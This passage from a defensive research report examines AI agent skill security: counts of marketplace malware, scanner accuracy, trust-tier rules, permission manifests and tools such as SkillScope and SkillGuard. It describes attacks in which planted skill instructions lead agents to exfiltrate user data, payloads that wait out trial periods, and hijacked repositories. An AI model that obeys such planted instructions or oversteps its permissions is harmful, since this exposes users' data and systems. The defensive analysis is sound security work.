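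A third figure, 36.8%, has caused confusion. It comes from the security firm Snyk, where Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. They found an issue of some kind in 1,467 skills (36.8%), a critical issue in 534 (13.4%) and confirmed malice in 76 (1.9%). The 1,467 include skills that read public web pages or handle payments, which may be entirely legitimate. Yet Snyk called the 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the headline of its own blog post, according to the reference list of Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*. Jiang and colleagues cite the 36.8% correctly in their survey, as the share with "at least one security flaw". The 76 are again a minimum, because Snyk's staff did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged.

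None of these studies counted skills that do the wrong thing in new conditions, so the 26.1% can't be used to estimate how often learned skills mis-generalise.

### Counting ClawHavoc

ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills. Li and colleagues report that the attackers behind ClawHavoc gave their packages names close to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings, so that the packages ranked above the real ones.

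Published counts of the malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184. They come from different firms that counted different things within a few days:

- Koi Security began to audit the marketplace in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on 1 February. Its first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%.
- Antiy CERT, a security response team, extended the analysis. By 5 February it had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677.
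- Snyk's 76, also published on 5 February, are only the skills that its staff had confirmed by hand. Snyk counted each skill once, however many versions existed, and did not limit the count to one campaign.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives another count, 335, without explaining the method. The number is close to 341, so it may come from the same audit. The larger figures don't necessarily contradict the smaller ones, because Antiy worked later and traced packages through their publishers.

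The share of the marketplace is less certain than the count. *SkillGate* (2026) puts the 1,184 at roughly 20% of the listed skills, which implies a marketplace of about 5,900. The same 1,184 would be 30% of the 3,984 skills that Snyk counted as ever hosted there by 3 February, and 11% of the 10,700 that ClawHub held within weeks of its launch. Koi's 12% is the easiest to interpret, because its count and its total come from one audit.

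A count of malicious packages also overstates the number of attackers. Guo and colleagues recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, some from the edit history of deleted files. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and 86% of the skills used the same trick, a fake "required" program that the user or agent had to install first.

### How accurate the scanners are

Some marketplaces now scan the skills they list. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), ClawHub and skills.sh each use three scanners, while skillsmp.com and skills.rest use none.

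Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. A language model had written 3,214 of the malicious skills, and each of these had shown its harmful behaviour in a sandbox. The rest were the 703 from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The results for six configurations show how the scanners trade one error for the other:

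| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The top three scanners use a language model and catch most attacks, but they also flag many harmless skills that install a helper program or ask for a password. Even these scanners do worse on planted instructions than on code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in text, and only 35.8% of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers.

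The ranking depends heavily on the test set. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, caught 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard dropped to 74.0%. VirusTotal did well because most of the real skills delivered known malware. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 9.1% of the skills that stole login details directly. The full set overrepresents rarely used attacks, because it spreads its attacks almost evenly over 108 combinations, many of which real attackers have hardly used. That makes it more useful for judging what an attacker could get past a scanner, though the 703 real skills better reflect what attackers did in early 2026.

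Two of the favorable results partly reflect how the researchers chose their samples. VirusTotal flagged only four of 4,000 benign skills, but all 4,000 had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the skills it scanned on ClawHub as a whole. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors catch 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills, but its staff had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so a high score was close to guaranteed. Guo and colleagues' 28.7% for Snyk's scanner comes from a harder test, but the scanner reached only 77.2% even on the 703 real skills.

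*After the Party* (2026), an audit of the OpenClaw registry, found that its scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the truly harmful material. A majority vote among the scanners was not a reliable substitute for checked labels. One reason is that scanners seldom flag the same skills. Koc (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of them. The scanners partly look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which warns of risky instructions, had flagged only 14.

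Holzbauer and colleagues tried to separate false alarms from real ones by looking at the project around each skill. They sampled 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, and paired each with the GitHub repository that contained it. Another model then checked whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation, since a command that looks alarming on its own may be normal in a project for managing servers. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

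The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. It isn't an error rate either, because nobody knows which of the 2,887 were truly malicious. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but finding no malicious case in a sample of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The study gives good reason to think that most warnings are false, but that isn't enough to clear any particular skill.

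### What a warning is worth

How far to believe a warning depends on how common malicious skills are. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and f the share of benign skills that it wrongly flags. Then

share of warnings that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The share of a scanner's warnings that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are. If a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, its results on 100,000 skills can vary widely. At the 0.16% malicious rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, it catches 152 of the 160 malicious skills but also flags 4,992 benign ones, so about 3% of its warnings are correct. At a 12% rate, like that of ClawHub at the time of Koi's audit, the same scanner catches 11,400 of the 12,000 malicious skills and wrongly flags 4,400 benign ones,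 so about 72% of its warnings are correct.

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured imply that fewer than 1% of the warnings from Sentry's full mode would be right. About 26% of VirusTotal's warnings would be right, but it would miss nearly four in five malicious skills. *MalSkills* shows that screening can still be useful when malicious skills are rare. About 65% of its warnings were right, because it wrongly flagged only about 220 of 150,000 skills. But the reviewers checked only the flagged skills, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed.

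In the example, 8 of the 94,856 skills that pass the scan are malicious at the lower rate, or about one in 12,000, compared with 600 of 84,200 at the higher rate, or about one in 140. A clean scan is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a skill from a marketplace under attack than for one from a quiet source, which gives a host program good reason to consider provenance as well as the scan result. The false alarms also favour a mild response to flagged skills. At the lower rate, deleting them all would remove 4,992 good skills to stop 152 malicious ones, whereas a low tier and a human review would only delay the good ones.

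Malice should usually be rare among skills that an agent distilled from its own runs, so most malware warnings about those would be false.

### Content that changes after the check

All these checks apply to a package as it is when it is checked. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, depended on outside addresses that could supply code or instructions while the skill was in use. Whoever controls such an address can change what the agent reads while the published files stay harmless and their signature stays valid.

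Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its skill instructs the agent to check the site every few hours for a new version and to overwrite its own skill files with whatever the site provides. The operator could therefore send new instructions to every agent that follows the skill. Snyk claims a reach of 1.5 million users, but it counts the site's whole user base as agents that run the skill, and it recommends its own scanner in the same report.

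The address of a skill can also change hands. The marketplaces skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to files on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose links led to seven repositories under abandoned account names. Anyone could have registered those names and put different files behind the old listings, so the researchers reserved them. Few people were at risk, since the affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. ClawHub is less exposed to this attack because it distributes its own copies.

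A marketplace can close this route by storing a fixed copy of what it checked, and Snyk advises authors to put everything a skill needs inside the package. Fixed copies don't protect against changes in the surrounding software. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* points out that OpenClaw didn't guarantee skill developers stable interfaces. If an interface changes, an untouched skill may return incomplete results without reporting an error, and the agent may base its next decisions on them.

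## Raising and lowering trust after use

Each run of a skill provides evidence that checking its package cannot, and most tier schemes let a skill's level change with its record. Most of their designers would reduce a skill's freedom after a violation, a run in which the skill does something harmful or forbidden, but they disagree about how a skill should gain freedom.

### Rules for promotion and demotion

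Jiang and colleagues would promote a skill from supervised to autonomous execution once it has behaved reliably over several runs, and demote it after a single violation. They don't say how many runs are enough. The asymmetry makes statistical sense, because one more clean run barely changes the estimate of a skill's violation rate, whereas one violation proves that the rate isn't zero. An undeserved promotion can also do more harm than an unnecessary demotion, since it can lead to an irreversible payment rather than a waste of a reviewer's time.

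Xu and Yan also let a skill move up a tier if its history is clean, and they demote or remove it if it makes unexpected tool calls or probes the limits of its permissions. They compare the resulting incentive to reputation systems in software registries, where authors who want their packages widely used have to keep them clean. This may work on publishers who care about their reputation, but it does little to deter an attacker who opens a new account for each campaign, and a learned skill has no author to respond to the incentive.

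Under Larsen and Moghaddam's rule, ordinary software may lower a skill's trust level after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it, so an agent that has read a planted instruction cannot promote a skill by itself. Larsen and Moghaddam do not say how other results should change the level, so the person who decides has no threshold to apply.

Metere does not allow a skill's trust level to rise during a session. The operator sets all levels before the host program reads outside material, because after that point an attacker may have shaped any evidence that seems to support raising them. Between sessions, the operator can still verify a skill and record a higher level in its signed manifest. If the operator stops trusting a signer mid-session, Metere wants the host program to evict that signer's skills at the next attempted action, but lists the mechanics as an open problem.

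*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most explicit formula. Let ρ be the share of a skill's outputs in the latest batch that a person had to correct. A skill is promoted only if ρ is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, any automatic quality score is high enough, and a person signs off. It is demoted automatically if ρ exceeds another limit or if the inputs look too unfamiliar. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary noise doesn't move a skill back and forth between levels. A rate suits drafting text, where one error does little harm, better than it suits deleting files. Read literally, the formula would also block the promotion of a skill that never needed a correction, because its ρ would always be zero and so never lower than three batches earlier.

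*Skill-as-API* (2026), which grades agents that call each other's skills, instead lowers an agent's level after it completes a joint task, as well as after three consecutive failures. Success counts only as evidence for a later promotion, which keeps agents from accumulating old access. But the three-failure rule can take a long time to demote an unreliable agent. An agent that fails one request in ten, at random, would make about 1,110 requests on average before triggering it.

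A demotion must also reach every copy of the skill. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in which the hosting platforms removed malicious skills within twelve hours of notification, but copies survived on mirror sites and users' machines. The Agent Skills framework has no way to pass a revocation on to those copies.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a skill commits a violation with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

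(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. The skill may be much safer than that, perhaps flawless, but its record is still compatible with one violation per hundred runs, or one every five days at twenty runs a day.

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Chance that a skill with a 1% violation rate gets this far |
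|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A skill that fails once in 100 runs, on average, has about a 60% chance of completing fifty supervised runs without a failure. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, more than many skills will complete under supervision. *Learning by Doing* uses a slightly more cautious trust value, which is 0.89 after thirty successes. That allows for a failure rate of 11%, compared with 9.5% by the formula above.

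Demoting the skill after one violation gives limited protection if it can regain its tier with another 50 clean runs. It then alternates on average between 65 supervised runs and 100 autonomous ones, so it still spends about 60% of its runs at the higher tier. Each autonomous period ends with a violation, which may be irreversible. Weber and Taneja require a new human sign-off for every return to the higher tier, which at least gives someone a chance to find out what went wrong.

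### When the record misleads

These figures assume that runs are independent, future runs resemble past ones, and somebody notices every violation. None of these conditions holds on the production machine for the invented disk-cleaning skill with thirty clean runs.

Thirty runs on near-identical test machines are closer to one observation than to thirty. *Learning by Doing* similarly counts a failed attempt and its retries as a single case when it gathers evidence for a new skill. To assess trust, a host program could count machines or teams instead of runs.

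The record also contains no production runs, so it gives no upper bound on the violation rate in production. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents that help run energy systems, calls for promotion evidence from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. Ten trials on different teams' machines, some with valuable files in the temporary folder, would reveal more about the disk-cleaning skill than another hundred on the test machines.

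A skill's environment can also change even if the skill stays in place. Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a web page can change the behaviour of a skill that visits it without editing the skill. Conditions can also change without an attacker, as when a team starts saving results in a folder that used to hold only scratch files. A new version of the model may also follow the old instructions differently. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would rerun stored tests and automatically demote an agent if a model upgrade or production evidence pushed its results past a threshold. *A-CPES* calls for revalidation whenever an agent's memory or tools change. However, rerunning the old tests would not reveal the new use of the folder, because those tests contain no valuable files.

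If reviewers notice only a share d of violations, n apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 3/(d·n). If they notice half, 300 such runs give a limit of 2%. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either a competent skill or a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors in the queue. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would also give a rough estimate of d. A verifier that checks only free disk space can't detect lost files, so d is zero for that kind of violation.

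An attacker can deliberately break all three assumptions. Payloads in one branch of ClawHavoc waited for particular prompts, and Li and colleagues cite skills that were harmless at first but built to receive a payload once enough people had installed them. Such a skill commits no violations during the trial, so no number of trial runs will expose it. A clean record is therefore much better evidence against random faults than against malice. Attackers who know the promotion threshold also know how long to wait. Larsen and Moghaddam keep a skill's level in its own header, where agents can read it, so a planted instruction could tell the agent to act only when the level is "full".

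### Names, versions and edits

A skill's record also has to be tied to a particular version. Li and colleagues point out that approval in the Agent Skills framework follows a skill's identity, so anyone who takes over a publisher's account can send out a harmful version as a routine update that inherits the old one's approval and users. An agent's own edits create the same problem. If the agent widens the disk-cleaning skill from one folder to all temporary folders, the thirty clean runs came from a procedure the skill no longer follows.

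Metere's rule that any edit cancels the "tested" level closes this gap. An edit is detectable because it changes the skill's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact content. The drawback is that a skill that keeps improving may never earn trust. If it runs ten times a day and the agent revises it every week, each version collects 70 runs, and the upper limit on its violation rate never falls below about 4%. Reaching 1% would take a month without edits, since even a spelling correction would restart the count.

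Version pinning, which Jiang and colleagues recommend, is looser than pinning to a hash. The user stays on a chosen version instead of always taking the latest, so neither compromised updates nor security fixes spread automatically. A version number protects the user only if the registry never changes the files behind it, whereas a hash exposes such a change.

Neither method covers code that a skill fetches while it runs. Li and colleagues describe scripts that list the software they need without fixing its version. At each run, uv, a common Python tool, downloads the current version without notifying the user. A record tied to the skill's hash would also have to cover the exact versions of this software.

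Metere adds a rule for edits during a session. Any attempt by an agent to edit a skill it has loaded counts as an irreversible action, which needs approval, and the log records the hashes from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. This ensures that the text in use is the text somebody verified, but it doesn't help a skill build up a record if the skill changes between sessions.

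Re-testing a skill after each edit is faster than waiting for real runs. A host program might replay 300 stored cases in an afternoon, while 300 real runs might take a month, but the result covers only situations like those in the stored cases. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) presents a method for estimating how a single update to a skill shifts an agent's behaviour, which could help identify the edits that need the full set. The method has been validated for only one trait, the tendency to seek out data, on 63 public skills from one repository, and an attacker could in principle craft edits that evade it.

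Keeping two versions of a skill side by side would avoid much of the conflict between improvement and trust. *Learning by Doing* makes every version permanent, requires that a new one never silently replace one that works, and lets a reviewer restore an earlier one. A host program could apply the same idea to trust tiers by keeping the proven version at the tier it has earned and letting the new one only draft actions until it has its own record. Improvements would reach users later. If an edit repairs a dangerous fault, the old version should instead lose its tier at once.

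### Evidence on promotion and demotion

No published study seems to have measured how well promotion or demotion rules work on skills in real use. The benchmark by Shang and colleagues tested promotion only as a way of choosing which skills the agent saw.

The closest thing to a test of changing trust is a simulation in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. It follows ten invented skills over 20 time steps and recalculates their trust scores under 100 random weightings of the evidence. When the evidence about a skill was mixed, such as good behaviour but weak provenance, the scores varied by at least a quarter of their average. A skill averaging 0.60 would then often score anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75, so its trust level would depend on how a company weighted provenance against behaviour. In a separate model of decay, skills with active maintainers stayed above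 0.70 for 180 days. These results only show how the formula behaves with made-up evidence, not whether skills with high scores cause less harm.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which a second language model graded written advice, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for practical next steps dropped to 0.770. A demotion rule based only on the average might have missed that drop, which supports their decision to track each quality separately. Switching to another way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. They did not promote or demote any skill in the pilot, and they reported no confidence intervals.

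Larsen and Moghaddam outline a trial that would come closer. One department would move a skill from shadow to full autonomy, with a person approving each increase in autonomy. The trial would measure how long this took, how often results worsened, and how often staff had to undo a change. They have not reported results from such a trial.

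## Permission scoping: what a skill may touch

A trust tier depends on someone's judgement of a skill, which can be wrong. A permission scope limits the harm from a wrong judgement by setting which actions the host program allows while the skill is in use, and on which targets. If the disk-cleaning skill's scope covers one folder on the test machines, the skill cannot delete files anywhere else, even if it has a good record.

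### Needs, declarations and limits

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the privileges its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, and the phone system Android applies it by making each app list the permissions it wants. For a skill, the principle involves three sets of actions:

- 𝒟 contains the actions that the skill declares.
- H contains the actions that the host program's own policy permits.
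- N(p) contains the actions that the user's request p requires.

A host program that took declarations seriously would allow only what is in both of the first two sets:

S = 𝒟 ∩ H.

The over-privilege for request p is whatever is in S but not in N(p). Most agents ignore 𝒟 when they decide what to allow, so S equals H.

A skill's declared permissions restrict nothing until a host program enforces them. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, treats these declarations as one input to the host's decision about what to allow, alongside the rules of the user, the workspace and the platform. A malicious author can declare more permissions than the skill needs, and an honest author can forget one that only a few tasks require, which makes a strict host program block legitimate work.

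### A manifest for the disk-cleaning skill

A manifest needs a vocabulary of capabilities. Six kinds are enough for the invented disk-cleaning skill:

| Capability | What the manifest should specify | What the disk-cleaning skill needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network host | Each address | None |
| Readable path | Folders or files | The temporary folder |
| Reversible write | Places where the host program can restore the old version | Its own log file |
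| Deletion | Folder, age and number of files | Old files in the temporary folder |
| Process | Programs the skill may start | One that reports free space |
| Payment | Payee and upper limit | None |

Written out, with invented folder and machine names, the manifest might look like this:

```yaml
skill: free-disk-space
machines: ["test-*"]
network_hosts: []
readable_paths: ["/srv/build-tmp"]
reversible_writes: ["/srv/logs/free-disk-space.log"]
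deletion:
  paths: ["/srv/build-tmp"]
  older_than_days: 7
  max_files_per_run: 500
processes: ["df"]
payments: none
```

The only program on the list is `df`, which reports free space. Deletions have to go through the host program's file tool, so that the host can check each file's path and age. Reversible deletions would be safer, but moving the files to a holding folder on the same disk would free no space, so the company would need a second disk.

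Only the `machines` line protects the team's results. Without it, the manifest would also allow deletion in the folder of the same name on the production machine. A host program could add the line automatically from the skill's record. All thirty successful runs took place on test machines, so the scope could start with those machines, and nobody would have to foresee why production is different. But someone must then widen the scope for each new group of machines, and an administrator who tires of this and enters "all machines" removes the protection.

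Real capability lists divide the actions differently. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups, including storage, network, hardware and secrets. To test the list, the researchers marked every instruction to act on a particular resource in 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. They found such instructions in 784 of the skills, and the list covered 1,407 of the 1,408 objects mentioned.

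The list has good coverage, but its entries are too coarse. It has no object for payments, so a payment would presumably count as a call to an external service, just as a request for the weather forecast would. Overwriting a file is also a single permission, whether or not the host program can restore the old version.

### Permissions for a skill or for a workspace

A company can attach permissions to each skill, or to the agent or workspace in which all the skills run. Workspace permissions are simpler to enforce, because the host program does not need to trace each command to a skill. But they have to cover everything any skill in the workspace needs, so if nine skills work offline and a tenth sends email, all ten can send email.

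Permissions for each skill can be narrower, but the host program must attribute every command to a skill, and in most agents nothing records which skill an instruction came from. Another difficulty, which Xia and colleagues point out, is that skills are meant to work in many places, whereas tools, login details and approval rules belong to one place. The author of a published skill can't know what a customer's folders are called or which of them hold valuable data. So it makes sense for the author to describe what the skill needs in general terms, and for the actual targets to be set in each workspace.

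Running a skill in a separate helper agent, called a subagent, combines the two approaches. Xia and colleagues note that Claude Code can load chosen skills into a subagent whose tool permissions the user configures separately. If the subagent has only one skill, the host program can apply that skill's limits to everything the subagent does.

Either kind of permission fails if the agent has another way to perform the restricted action. Xia and colleagues turned their requirements into checks, applied them to two agent systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and found a shell route that the rules for file tools did not cover. A rule that keeps the file tool out of a folder is of little use if the agent can reach that folder from the command line.

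### What a skill's tool list does in current products

In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field lets a skill use the listed tools without an approval prompt, but it does not restrict the skill to those tools. According to Anthropic's documentation as of August 2026, this permission ends when the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions remain in the context. A skill's author can keep the permission narrow by naming one bundled script, so that only commands matching that script run without a prompt.

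A skill can be granted more access than its task needs. In an example that Xia and colleagues take from the documentation for GitHub's Copilot CLI, a skill converts images with a single script but can pre-approve the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A user who accepts this to avoid prompts for that script also pre-approves other shell commands.

Claude Code also has a field, `disallowed-tools`, that does restrict a skill by removing the listed tools while the skill is active. This restriction also ends with the user's next message, so the tools return while the skill's instructions are still in the context. The field is a Claude Code extension, not part of the shared Agent Skills format, and uploading a skill that contains it to Anthropic's website or skills API fails with an error. A portable skill can therefore include a request for fewer permission prompts, but not this restriction.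 The skill's author writes both fields, so `disallowed-tools` helps guard against mistakes but doesn't stop a dishonest author.

Skills have less control over their tool permissions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As of May 2026, OpenAI's guide to Codex skills describes no field that limits or pre-approves a skill's tools. An optional file, `openai.yaml`, sets the skill's appearance, whether Codex may choose the skill by itself, and which tools the skill depends on. AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a set of third-party technical notes, states that Codex ignores `allowed-tools`.

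The limits in Codex come from settings for the whole session. OpenAI says that, by default, the versions that run on a user's computer have no network access and can write only to the active workspace. A separate setting in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* controls whether Codex may show the user requests to run a skill's scripts. If it may not, OpenAI's sample settings indicate that Codex rejects them automatically. A code change titled *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata* lets an individual skill declare the network access it needs and the folders it reads and writes, but leaves enforcement to a later change.

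On Google's agent platform, loading a skill expands what the agent can do. According to Google Cloud, the agent starts with a small set of skills, and a skill's tools enter its context only when it loads that skill. Administrators limit this with rules written in ordinary language, which the platform checks before it loads a skill or runs a tool. One example rule forbids loading any skill that can send messages if the conversation already contains text from emails, web pages or uploaded documents. Another allows the agent to install only four named software packages.

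| Product | What the skill's own files can change | What limits the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Which tools skip the prompt or disappear, until the next message | The user's permission settings |
| Codex | Appearance, automatic use and tool dependencies | Sandbox and approval settings for the session |
| Google's agent platform | Which tools enter the context | Administrators' written rules |

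Google's first example depends on what has happened in the session, which a fixed list of tools cannot express. A skill that sends email is acceptable in a fresh session but risky after the agent has read a stranger's web page. However, a rule in ordinary language needs interpretation. It may be less obvious whether a skill "can send messages" than whether a tool is on a list.

### When the need depends on the request

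A skill's fixed manifest can't exactly match the permissions needed, because these change with each request. For example, "Free some disk space" requires permission to delete files, while "How full is the disk?" only requires permission to read disk usage. An agent might load the disk-cleaning skill for both requests, and the skill's instructions would lead it to delete files each time.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public skill, deep-work, that goes beyond what the user asks for. The skill records a user's periods of concentrated work and charts them. When the user asks for a chart of the last seven days, its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and the history of typed commands. Sending the report would be legitimate if the user had asked for it.

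SkillScope looks for such actions with a definition that depends on the request. It considers only sensitive kinds of action, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. A sensitive action a is over-privileged for request p if

p does not authorise a, or a is unnecessary for p.

A request authorises an action if it covers the operation, the data, the destination and the side effects. An action is unnecessary if the skill can perform the essential steps and give the user what they asked for without it. These definitions apply only to what a skill does, so they don't cover a permission that it holds but never uses, although an attacker might later use it.

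SkillScope applies the definition in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of the skill's actions from both the instructions and the scripts. Each action is an operation with a target, such as "send, report", and the links show the order of the actions, the flow of data and the calls to scripts.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones.
3. For each doubtful action, SkillScope follows the paths in the graph that lead to it. A model turns each path into a plausible user request and creates any sample files the request needs.
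4. SkillScope runs the skill twice for each request, once unchanged and once with the doubtful action disabled. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still achieved the goal.

If the user asks "How full is the disk?", the second run succeeds without deleting anything, so SkillScope would flag the deletion. If the request is "Free some disk space", the second run fails, and the deletion counts as both authorised and necessary. SkillScope would give the same verdict on the production machine, because neither test checks whether anybody needs the files.

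### How well SkillScope finds over-privilege

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope with GPT-5.1 on 200 public skills that they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. They compared it with six existing scanners:

| Tool | Over-privileged skills found, of 100 | Other skills wrongly flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 81 | 26 |
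| Caterpillar | 62 | 41 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 45 | 37 |
| MASB | 19 | 28 |
| Nova-Proximity | 14 | 32 |

The comparison favours SkillScope because the other tools look mainly for malicious or dangerous skills and were not designed to judge whether an action is necessary for a particular request. Comparing SkillScope with a version that lacks the paired runs gives better evidence that the method works. In that version, a model judged necessity by reading alone. It found 82 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 25 others.

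Wu and colleagues then applied SkillScope to 68,312 public skills and found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. Reviewers checked a sample of 300 of these findings and upheld about 94%, but they did not look for skills that SkillScope had missed. Most over-privilege probably comes from careless design, since the 9.6% is about sixty times the share of skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious in a different collection. In 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, at least some of the over-privileged actions came from the written instructions, which a scan of the scripts alone would not cover.

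SkillScope generated 16,743 requests, and 7,033 of them (42%) triggered over-privileged actions. This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because SkillScope generates its requests to reach actions that already look suspicious.

### Rewriting the skill

SkillScope fixes over-privileged actions by rewriting the skill. It adds a condition before each one, such as an instruction to send the report only if the user asks the agent to. If the action is inside a script, a model splits the script into separate parts, and the instructions specify when the agent should use each part.

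In the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly flagged, the rewriting cut the number of over-privileged actions, counted separately for each request, by 89%, from 472 to 54. Thirteen skills still had at least one. The agent completed all 249 legitimate tasks, although 13 no longer produced an equivalent output. When Wu and colleagues simply removed the over-privileged actions instead, 105 of the 249 tasks failed, which is strong evidence that the same action can be excessive for one request and essential for another.

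The 249 tasks appear to be the same ones SkillScope derived its conditions from, so the rewritten skills may do worse on requests that nobody anticipated. Wu and colleagues also ran the rewritten skills on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where between 27 and 38 of the original 279 over-privileged actions still occurred. They took the 279 from their own test environment and did not run the unmodified skills on each product, so the reduction may include actions that Claude Code, for example, would have declined anyway.

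The analysis and rewriting used about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace would run this process once for each version, and every user could then install the result.

The main weakness is that the new conditions are only text, which the host program doesn't enforce. The model that follows the skill also decides whether each condition holds. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining 54 cases to conditions that the agent overlooked among the surrounding instructions. A planted instruction might also make the model wrongly conclude that the user had asked for the forbidden action. Rewriting is therefore a good way to repair carelessly written skills, but stopping an attacker requires a limit that the host program enforces and the model can't waive.

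### Checking every tool call

SkillGuard enforces limits on skills in the host program. Before the agent uses a tool, SkillGuard translates the call into a permission, such as reading a file or posting to the web, and looks for it in the session's policy. That policy combines the workspace's defaults, the manifests of the loaded skills and any approvals from the user. Each entry can allow an action, forbid it or require confirmation. It can also limit the action to certain folders or exclude certain commands.

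Shell commands need an extra step, because a single command can run a script that does many things. In SkillGuard, a second, read-only agent reads the command and the scripts it calls, then lists the permissions they need. In one test, an attacker had added a step to a skill that edits Word documents. The step ran a "backup" script that uploaded the document to the attacker's server. The second agent recognised that the script would post to the web. The manifest did not include that permission, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

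For SkillGuard, two of the researchers wrote each skill's manifest by hand after reading the clean version of the skill and, where necessary, trying it out. The manifest is therefore an estimate of what the skill needs across all its tasks. SkillGuard does not work out what a particular task needs, so the disk-cleaning skill would keep its permission to delete even when the user only asked how full the disk was.

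Pan and colleagues tested the system on 50 cases from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with altered versions that contain a harmful instruction. They state that the manifests held 171 entries and averaged 7.4 per skill, which would mean about 23 different skills, so several cases probably share one. In the "contextual" version of each attack, the harmful step looks like a natural part of the work. In the "obvious" version, it does not. Each cell gives the number without SkillGuard, then with it:

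| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39, then 27 of 50 | 28, then 18 of 50 | 39, then 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12, then 3 of 50 | 24, then 7 of 50 | 40, then 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2, then 1 of 50 | 3, then 2 of 50 | 29, then 29 of 41 |
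| All three | 53, then 31 of 150 | 55, then 27 of 150 | 108, then 100 of 124 |

The attack success rate (the share of runs in which the harmful instruction achieved its effect) fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for contextual attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. Claude Code's starting rate was low partly because of caution and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks, harmful or not. All three models are small, so the rates may not apply to the vendors' strongest models.

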